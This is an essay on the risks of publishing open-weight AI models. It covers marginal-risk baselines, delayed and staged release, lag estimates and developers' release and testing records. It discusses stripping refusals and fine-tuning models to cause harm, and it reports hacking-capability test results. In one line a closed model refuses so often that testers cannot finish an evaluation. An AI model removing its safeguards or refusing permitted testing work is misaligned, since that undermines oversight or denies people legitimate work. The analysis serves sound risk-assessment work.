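Consider an invented case in which a company distils its closed flagship into a student that runs on a laptop. On 100 hacking tasks, the teacher completes 80 and the student, with its refusals removed, completes 50. It may seem safe to publish a model so much weaker than one already on sale. But the teacher is a poor baseline, because its developer can monitor customers and close their accounts. The student's marginal risk depends on the best model that an attacker can already use without supervision:

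| Attacker's hardware | Best open model already available | Best after the release | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laptop | 20 tasks | 50 tasks | 30 tasks |
| Servers | 65 tasks | 65 tasks | 0 tasks |

The release adds nothing for an attacker with servers but a lot for one with only a laptop. If another company had already published a laptop-sized model that completed 48 tasks, the attacker with a laptop would gain only two. If no open model of any size completed more than 20 tasks, both attackers would gain 30. The student and its teacher are the same in all these cases, so testing only those two models can't show whether the student is safe to publish.

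The open models already available are the real baseline for judging a release, and they improve quickly. British government testers judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. A joint British and American evaluation in July found K3 better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but still well behind the newest closed models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had reported by September that Zhipu's newest open model was about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. A student model somewhat better than GLM-5.2 at hacking could have been the most dangerous open model in June yet added little by the autumn, except for people who couldn't run the larger models.

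An overall hacking score can also hide a particular skill. A student might score lower on average than existing open models but still have learned from its teacher's traces how to attack one kind of industrial equipment that no existing open model can attack. The test therefore has to cover each serious threat separately.

Wallace and colleagues pointed out a weakness in this procedure when they tested gpt-oss. If ten successive releases each raise the best open score by two tasks, every developer can say that its own model added little, but attackers can now complete 20 more tasks. Comparing each model with a fixed earlier baseline as well as with the latest releases would reveal the total, but not which developer should have stopped. Test scores also have no fixed relation to harm. Completing 30 more tasks might make no difference if every real attack needs a step that the model still can't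 do, while completing two more might matter a great deal if they include that step.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Evidence could settle several of these disputes. Researchers can measure how fast organisations repair flaws, and whether novices with a model do better at harmless laboratory work than novices without one. Amodei wants tests of this kind for both open and closed models before release. The two sides also agree more than the fight in July suggested. Amodei and Lambert both think that an American ban wouldn't keep open models from people who want to misuse them, because those people would ignore it or download the models elsewhere.

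Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same estimates. Suppose publishing a model would save businesses a billion dollars a year but create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Some people would weigh that against the benefits, as governments do when they set speed limits. Others would refuse to accept any avoidable chance of such an attack, however useful the model was.

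People also differ over whom they fear most. Someone who mainly fears a few companies or governments controlling AI may accept more risk from anonymous attackers to prevent it, while someone who mainly fears attackers may accept more concentrated control.

The letter's signatories and Amodei also disagree about who has to prove their case. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants developers to test for dangers before anyone has been harmed. The signatories' standard would not block useful models over dangers that may never appear. But if a published model turns out to be dangerous, people will already have the weights by the time the harm is demonstrated.

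## Releasing the larger model first and the open one later

Under delayed open release, a developer publishes a model only after replacing it with a stronger one. Supporters hope the wait gives everyone time to find the model's dangers and prepare for them. How much time it gives depends largely on how soon other developers publish an equally capable model.

### GPT-2 came out in the opposite order

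The best-known early example of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI thought people might use to produce propaganda or spam. OpenAI published the weights in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest:

| Month | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says the purpose was to allow time between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Four research groups studied the full-size model while it was still private. One, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The three larger sizes scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to publish the largest. Another group showed that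 fine-tuning could make GPT-2 write extremist propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of real misuse.

The wait didn't produce a reliable defence. In August OpenAI said a program for detecting machine-written text would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful. The detector it published in November caught about 95% of the largest model's text.

OpenAI also couldn't control the timing alone. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers cooperated, including Hugging Face, which held back its large version, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which staged the release of a similar model, Grover. But by November others had released models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI finished its schedule mainly to give later developers a complete example. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute,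 told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

Developers of closed models now usually begin with the strongest model. A full version of the process would look like this:

1. Test the new model privately, and give trusted defenders early access if it has a dangerous ability.
2. Offer it to customers through a monitored service, and fix problems as they appear.
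3. Launch a stronger successor.
4. Test the older model, or a student distilled from it, with its refusals removed.
5. Publish those weights if the tests and the state of society's defences allow it.

The release order affects what a developer knows before it releases the second model. OpenAI could watch how people used a small GPT-2 before publishing a larger one, but the larger model might have had an ability that the small one lacked. A developer that releases its strongest model first has probably already seen most of what a weaker one can do. However, it has seen this with its filters running, and a distilled student often refuses less than its teacher, which is why the fourth step matters.

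The process also relies on keeping the weights secret during the first stages. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a service before publishing it, but the weights leaked after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives this example and says that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

Even a short wait can give outsiders a chance to test a model. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot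 then published the weights, according to TechInformed, so the wait gave defenders information but did not change the release.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. If the developer decides, outside testers may fear losing access to the next model for publishing unflattering results.

### Why the largest developers usually meet a danger first

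The case for starting with a controlled service assumes that a dangerous ability will first appear at a company that can control it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of why this is likely. They write a model's performance *p* as

$$p = f_t(i)$$

where *i* is the money spent on computing for training and *f<sub>t</sub>* describes how much performance that money buys at time *t*. Better chips and algorithms raise *f<sub>t</sub>* over time. This has an access effect, in which a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, and a performance effect, in which a fixed budget buys a better model.

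GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If an ability costs $100 million to create and its price keeps falling at that rate, it will cost $10 million after two years and $1 million after four, when a small company might afford it. By then, a developer that still spends $100 million can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. So when the first ability spreads, the largest developer may already have found the next dangerous one.

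Pilz and colleagues define the "critical period" as the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or careless people. In their basic model, they assume that each developer has only the abilities it trained itself, but published weights, stolen weights and distillation all shorten the period.

The largest developer won't always be the first to develop a dangerous ability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A small laboratory could build such a tool without any large company noticing. Large developers can also fail to notice an ability in their own models until many people are using them, so the critical period begins while nobody is preparing.

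### The adaptation buffer

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between the leading models and the widely available ones an adaptation buffer. Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. Toner objects that a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach, so preventing its spread would require controls on more and more people. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until governments had to watch anyone with enough soil. Toner thinks it is more realistic to delay the spread and use the time well.

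For a single ability, the length of the buffer is

$$B = t_{\text{open}} - t_{\text{shown}}$$

where *t*<sub>shown</sub> is the date when someone first demonstrates the ability and *t*<sub>open</sub> is the date when a model that has it becomes openly available. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* provides the dates for one case. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by July. The buffer for that level of hacking was therefore somewhere between four and seven months.

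Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the useful time. One is to delay *t*<sub>open</sub>, as developers do when they keep their newest models private. The other is to forecast the ability so that preparation can start before anyone demonstrates it. Companies already test how much their models help people with tasks related to biological weapons, and if such a test gives two months' warning, defenders have *B* plus two months.

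Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what people can do with the time. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick employees into giving up access to a company's files. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, so that there are fewer attempts, and train staff to recognise such emails, so that fewer attempts succeed. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a successful theft does less damage. None of these measures requires control over the model. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives people more time to assess new risks, choose responses like these and check whether they work.

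A buffer between the two releases helps little unless someone plans how to use it. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare it to a COVID-19 lockdown, which saves the most lives if people get vaccinated before it ends. China kept the virus out for two years but left many old people unvaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when it lifted its restrictions. Ee and Kraprayoon worry that hospitals, ports and water companies could be similarly unprotected when the buffer ends. These organisations often run old systems and can't hire enough security staff, so access to a powerful model doesn't help them much by itself. Governments would need to decide whom to protect first, pay for tools that work on those organisations' systems, and send engineers to install them.

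### How far behind open models are

The capability lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how long a buffer to expect. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared the two on hacking. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated the lag several times since 2025 and lists its results in *Open-weight models*. A separate 2026 comparison used 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

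| Source | What it measured | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Separate hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | July 2026 | Almost 7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | May 2026 | 4 |
| 17 benchmarks | Tests with public questions | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| 17 benchmarks | Tests with private questions | 2026 | 8 to 10 |

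AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from work a data analyst could do to work that needs an expert. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out 4.3 months earlier (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The lag had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

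AISI also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long task.

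Epoch AI's general figures come from an index that combines many benchmarks, and its scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Some of the uncertainty probably affects all the models in the same way, and averaging over several releases helps, but a change from three months to four is too small to show that the lag is growing.

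The comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 50%, and an open model doing the same. The lag was longer on private tests, which suggests that some open models have trained on public test questions or very similar ones. Private tests probably reflect ordinary use better, but they may exaggerate the lag. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

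All these figures describe abilities that open models have already matched, so they can't show how long the newest abilities will take to spread. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its results don't predict when open models will catch up with those two. A single skill can also spread faster than the average. If Zhipu's newest model had matched Mythos Preview at building complete attacks by September, as the House Homeland Security Committee reported, open models took at most five months to catch up on that skill.

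The date when an ability becomes "openly available" also depends on how reliable it has to be. In the joint government test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. If that rate is right, someone who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real networks are harder because, unlike the simulation, they have defenders who would notice repeated failures. In another test, which used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

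By the time an ability reaches open models, it may also be much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 for Opus 4.5, a closed model, and $0.28 for V4-Pro, an open one, at the developers' advertised prices. A budget of $1,000 would pay for 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 or about 3,570 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make up for a less reliable model by making many more attempts. The difference was smaller for GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models, which cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

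### A twelve-month delay when rivals wait four

Suppose a company demonstrates a model with a new hacking ability on 1 January and withholds the weights for twelve months. Its rivals publish a model with the same ability on 1 May. Attackers can use the rivals' model from that day, so withholding the company's weights for the remaining eight months would not stop them. If organisations need six months to repair the systems at risk, they finish on 1 July, two months after attackers gain access to the rivals' model.

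If *d* is the developer's own delay and *r* is the time until the first rival publishes, the buffer is whichever is shorter:

$$B = \min(d, r)$$

| Developer's delay | Rivals publish after | Buffer | Six-month repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 2 months | 4 months late |
| 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months late |
| 12 months | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months late |
| 12 months | 9 months | 9 months | 3 months early |

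If rivals take four months to catch up, increasing the delay from two months to four doubles the buffer, but increasing it from four to twelve adds nothing. To extend the buffer further, the developer has to slow its rivals or help defenders finish sooner. If the rivals are learning from its model, protecting its reasoning traces might delay them from 1 May to 1 July, giving defenders just enough time to finish the repairs. Giving defenders private access two months before the public demonstration would also give them enough time.

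A buffer that ends before every organisation has finished its repairs can still prevent much of the harm. Suppose organisations complete their repairs at a steady rate over the six months. With no buffer, the average organisation would be exposed for three months. With a four-month buffer, two thirds would finish in time, and the rest would be exposed for one month on average. Average exposure across all organisations would fall from three months to a third of a month, a reduction of 89%.

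That calculation is too optimistic if the organisations that finish last are hospitals and water companies, where an attack does the most damage. It also depends on a repair protecting people as soon as it is made. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. The fixes were already public, so the model could use them to find the flaws in the version people were still running. If a single successful attack could start a pandemic, protecting most organisations in time would not be enough.

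### Whether a stronger model makes the old one safer

A model keeps its abilities after a successor replaces it, so one that could help someone make a dangerous virus still can. Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at whichever models are currently the most capable and those aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Misuse calls for the second kind of policy, so knowing that a model is no longer the best helps little in judging whether it is safe to publish.

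The usual reply is that defenders can use the stronger model against people who have the weaker one. Pilz and colleagues think this could work for computer security, where a better model might find and repair flaws before a worse one finds them. Even if the two models were equally good, a large company could run many more copies. But the defenders need permission to change the systems at risk, and people have to test and install each repair. In Project Glasswing, repairs were already far behind discoveries. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

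The reply is even weaker in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good model for predicting proteins might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse model. Defenders would also need time for physical measures. Toner mentions checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. A newer model might speed up some of this work, but people would still have to stockpile the equipment.

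The launch of a successor is therefore a poor trigger for publishing a model with a dangerous ability. A developer that replaces its best model every three months would publish the old one after three months, even if defenders needed six to finish their repairs. It would be safer to wait until the repairs were done, or until the model's marginal risk was low because other open models already had the same ability. A successor can still be a useful minimum condition, since by then the developer has some experience with the older model and less to lose by giving it away.

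Old weights can also become more dangerous after publication. Toner worries that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking. A developer could test the old model with the newest tools before publishing it, but not with techniques that nobody has invented yet.

### Whether one developer's restraint matters

Even when rivals won't wait, as in the worked example, delaying an open release is useful until they release comparable models. If the developer of the strongest model published it at launch, the buffer would be zero. The present lag of several months exists because the companies with the strongest models keep them closed. Toner considers that arrangement valuable even though it can't last for any particular ability.

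Cooperation could lengthen the lag, as it briefly did with GPT-2. In August 2019 OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible", because several groups could have published a full-size model and none had. Three months later, at least one had. Those groups were mostly researchers who shared OpenAI's concerns. Today's rivals include Chinese companies that use open weights to win customers abroad, and they have much less reason to wait if an American company asks them to.

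Rivals may also take longer to match some abilities than others. If a developer trained its model on unusual data about industrial equipment and no competitor was close to matching it, a twelve-month delay could provide most of twelve months' protection. The same delay would do very little for ordinary programming. A distilled student that runs on a laptop could also end the buffer early for people who don't have servers.

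### What people lose by waiting

Weights released late are less attractive to anyone who wants the best model available. Ee and Kraprayoon also point out that restricting a model delays its benefits, makes the developer's claims about it hard to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without. Some safety researchers need the weights of current models, and by the time they get an older model's weights, its developer may have changed how it trains new models.

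But for many other purposes, a model that is several months old is good enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and office tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that even models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the leading closed models within a year.

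But this reply makes the safety problem harder. A model that is still useful to a programmer after six months may be as useful to a hacker, because both care more about what it can do than how it ranks. Waiting reduces the danger only if defenders fix something in the meantime. A developer that wants credit for a delay should therefore be able to name the fixes it is waiting for and report their progress.

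## What developers have released, and when

xAI comes closest to making delayed open release a policy. It has published two old Grok models but is late with a third, which it promised for about February 2026. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed and publish separate, smaller ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish their largest models on launch day or within about two weeks.

The table shows one release from each developer. For OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the interval runs from the launch of a leading closed model to the open release. For xAI, it starts with the launch of the released model's successor, and for Moonshot and Zhipu, with the announcement of the released model itself.

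| Developer | Larger or newer model | Open model | Interval | Published misuse tests | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3, February 2025 | Grok 2.5, August 2025 | 6 months | None | xAI's own |
| OpenAI | o3, April 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Nearly 4 months | Harmful fine-tuning in biology and hacking | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy |
| Google | Gemini 3, November 2025 | Gemma 4, April 2026 | Over 4 months | General safety tests | Apache 2.0 |
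| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth, announced only | Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | None | Weapons, hacking and child safety | Meta's own |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max, January 2025 | Qwen3-235B, April 2025 | 3 months | None in its technical report | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | None held back | R1, January 2025 | Same day | Refusal tests, eight months later | MIT |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | The same model, 27 July | 11 days | Hacking tests by two governments | Moonshot's own |
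| Zhipu | GLM-5.3, 14 August 2026 | The same model, late August | 2 weeks | Two hacking benchmarks | MIT for the smaller Flash version |

### xAI's promise to publish old flagships

At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, Elon Musk said xAI would publish each model once its successor was mature, and he expected Grok 3 to reach that point within a few months. When xAI published Grok 2.5 six months later, Musk called it the company's best model of the previous year and promised to publish Grok 3 "in about 6 months", according to People Matters. He gave no reason for the policy. Grok-1 fits the policy less well, because xAI published it in March 2024, before announcing its successor, Grok-1.5, later that month.

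Grok 3 was therefore due around February 2026. TechBriefly reported that Musk answered "Yes" that month when someone on X asked about making it openly available. But a year after the original promise, Reddit users were complaining that they still couldn't download it, according to 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. The weights don't appear to have come out since. The evidence for this is thin, though such a prominent release would be hard to miss.

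Safety is an unlikely reason for the delay in releasing Grok 3. Open models like Kimi K3 are already much more capable, so keeping Grok 3 private no longer gives defenders extra time. Releasing it would still give developers another model to distill reasoning traces from, because it has a reasoning mode.

xAI also published very little about Grok 2.5 besides the weights. European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* (2026) lists no paper, training code or data, and a model card that only explains how to run the model. xAI may well have learned how customers misused the model, but it didn't share this, so outsiders got an old model without the main safety benefit of waiting.

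### Separate open models from OpenAI and Google

Before gpt-oss, OpenAI hadn't published the weights of a language model since GPT-2. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing weights. OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model that summer, but in July it postponed the release to run more safety tests. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba went on to release models without comparable evaluations.

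OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5 two days later. The smaller gpt-oss was a new model that had never been the company's flagship, so its release resembles delayed open release only in timing. OpenAI has never promised to publish its previous model when it launches a new one.

OpenAI's stated grounds for the release were about risk. It ran a worst-case fine-tuning test. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and concluded that it wouldn't. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, thought this was the right standard for a company determined to publish.

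OpenAI did what it had said it would do for this release. Unusually, it also let outsiders examine its method beforehand. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed how the company had carried out the harmful fine-tuning, but not whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the outside recommendations the company followed and those it didn't.

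OpenAI has not made such releases regularly. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss for checking text against a content policy. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026), a study of 15 open-weight models, still used the original gpt-oss to represent OpenAI, alongside models that Google, DeepSeek and others had released that year.

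Google's releases have been more regular. The company develops Gemma alongside Gemini, using much of the same research, for people who want a model small enough to run on their own hardware. The largest Gemma 4 in that study has 31 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. According to Google's technical report on Gemma 3, it trained those models by distillation in the older sense, with the student learning to match a sample of 256 of the teacher's probabilities at each token.

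Google has never promised to publish Gemini, so withholding it doesn't contradict the company's policy. But people who download Gemma aren't getting the model that Google's customers use. When xAI published Grok 2.5, the researcher Sebastian Raschka noted in Analytics India Magazine that Gemma doesn't match Gemini, while Grok 2.5 was a real production model. For research on how a commercial system behaves, a company's old flagship model is more useful than a small model related to its current one.

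### Meta and Alibaba move between open and closed

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that the company should publish its best models because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. In line with that policy, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model, at launch.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model distilled partly from Behemoth, a teacher model about five times larger. Meta announced Behemoth but didn't release it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists Maverick, Gemma and Grok-1 as leading models with no safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning.

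In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. The following April, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model and said it hoped to open later versions. Meta had announced its change of direction in advance, but developers who had built on Llama because of the 2024 promise could not hold the company to that promise. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, still counted Meta among American developers of open models that August.

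Alibaba has published more open-weight models than almost any other developer, but it doesn't always publish its best ones. It offered Qwen2.5-Max only as a service in January 2025, then published the stronger Qwen3-235B three months later. It kept a new flagship, Qwen3-Max, closed in September 2025, then published Qwen3.5-397B the following February. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can earn money from both open and closed models. It has not committed to publishing its flagships after a fixed time, and outsiders can't predict which models it will open.

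### Chinese developers that publish their largest models

DeepSeek published R1 the day the model launched, and it has continued to publish its largest models, including V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. These releases are consistent with what its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview, that keeping a model closed gives a company only a temporary advantage and that publishing helps attract talented people.

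*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, eight months after the weights became available to download. This version included rates of unsafe responses, which outsiders did not have in January. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites the peer review as an example of good documentation, though it came too late to influence the release.

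Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, according to Keenable's *Thirteen open-weight models over 30B now ship permissively*. Moonshot had set the date in advance, so the wait was part of its launch schedule, not a pause to give defenders time to prepare.

On 14 August 2026, Zhipu, which also calls itself Z.ai, said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Zhipu deliberately trained this ability by having the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Selected security companies got access first, then other customers, and finally everyone.

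According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, said this was the first time he knew of that a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying a model's weights. The article also describes a public ledger in which Zhipu recorded 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Publishing the ledger was more than xAI did with Grok 2.5, and it gives maintainers specific flaws to fix.

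However, two weeks is very short. If organisations finished their repairs at a steady rate over six months, only about 8% would be done before the weights came out. Zhipu's other protections also depended on its control of the service. It limited the most sensitive exploit features to approved partners, but nobody needs approval to fine-tune a downloaded copy. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for as long as they use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

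The delay was a change for Zhipu. Its previous model, GLM-5.2, had refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

In November, Zhipu and Concordia turned the approach into a written policy. Tse and colleagues, several of whom work at Zhipu, sort models into three zones:

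| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model to cause harm | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with precautions by the developer and the sites that host the model | Release in stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | The model crosses a limit for a danger such as biological or cyber attacks | Suspend the release and reassess |

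The developer chooses a zone based on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after harmful fine-tuning, and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. They also want developers to review the combined effect of successive releases, because many small increases in risk can add up.

Zhipu's policy is more specific than anything xAI has published about its open releases, but it leaves the decision to the developer's overall judgement and sets no score that would settle it. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 to illustrate staged release but don't say which zone it was in or what the security partners found, so outsiders can't check whether Zhipu followed its policy. Outsiders will be better able to judge when tests give Zhipu a reason to withhold a model that is ready to publish.

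### Anthropic's staged access without open weights

Anthropic widens access to its models in steps, none of which includes publishing the weights. In April 2026 it restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives this as an example of how company safety policies are meant to work. Under these policies, a company sets a danger threshold in advance, and if a model crosses it, the company protects the model more strictly or does not release it publicly.

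About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

A closed developer can release a model even when its tests are inconclusive, because it can still restrict how people use the model. Zhang notes that Anthropic admitted in February that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released the model anyway, on a service where it could add filters or close accounts. A developer with the same doubt about an open model would have to resolve it before publishing.

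Anthropic's record is broadly consistent with its stated concern about misuse, but the company has not supplied any of the harmless open models that Amodei has called a public good. It could publish an old Claude model, or a small one distilled from it, once tests showed the release would add little risk. It has not announced a plan to do so.

### What the licences allow students to learn from

Anyone training a student model on an open model's traces has to check the open model's licence as well as its abilities. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences place no limits on using a model's outputs for training. When DeepSeek published R1, it explicitly stated that people could use it to distil other language models. OpenAI adds a usage policy to gpt-oss, but the Apache licence still makes it legally easy to use as a teacher.

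Other developers attach conditions:

| Model | Condition on training other models |
|---|---|
| Grok 2.5 | Nobody may use it to develop or train other large AI models |
| Llama 2 and 3 | Nobody may use the outputs to improve other large language models |
| Llama 3.1 and later | Allowed, but a published student's name must begin with "Llama" |
| Gemma 3 and earlier | Allowed, but a student trained to perform like Gemma inherits Google's list of forbidden uses |
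| Qwen2.5-72B | Allowed, but a published student's documentation must credit Qwen |

Grok 2.5's terms limit what the public gains from xAI's release policy. The Decoder reports that people may use the model freely for research and non-commercial projects, but another developer can't lawfully use it as the teacher for a competing large model. A small company might get more from Gemma 4, which Google published under Apache 2.0 after dropping its earlier terms.

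People don't always follow these conditions closely. DeepSeek named one of its students DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which includes the required word but not at the beginning. Tse and colleagues point out that restrictions tend to disappear when people alter a model and upload it again. A student's developer may then train on outputs from an altered copy without knowing that the original had conditions. The licence still helps guide established companies, which have lawyers and something to lose, but it does little to control what anonymous users do with the weights.

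### How few developers test for misuse of the weights

In May 2026, the American research institute RAND reviewed how developers test open models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined 37 families of open-weight models that developers released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their criteria, and most met none.

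Criteria PE1 to PE4 concern "proportional evaluation". Most existing tests were designed for closed models and measure the system as its developer intends to run it, with filters and refusals in place. Paskov and colleagues argue that tests of an open model should account for the additional risks of publishing it. This means measuring what the model can do after someone has switched off its filters and fine-tuned it to cause harm. Tse and colleagues add other changes to test for, such as merging the model with another or distilling it into a smaller one.

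The successful family was probably gpt-oss, which Casper and colleagues describe as the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls such tests uncommon and says researchers still don't know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

A count of families can make the problem look worse than it is because it weights every failure equally. A four-billion-parameter student that writes summaries doesn't need the same biology tests as a trillion-parameter flagship, and Tse and colleagues would ask for only light testing of models well behind the leading closed ones. But most of the families met none of the criteria, and during the period reviewed, DeepSeek and Moonshot published some of the most capable open models available.

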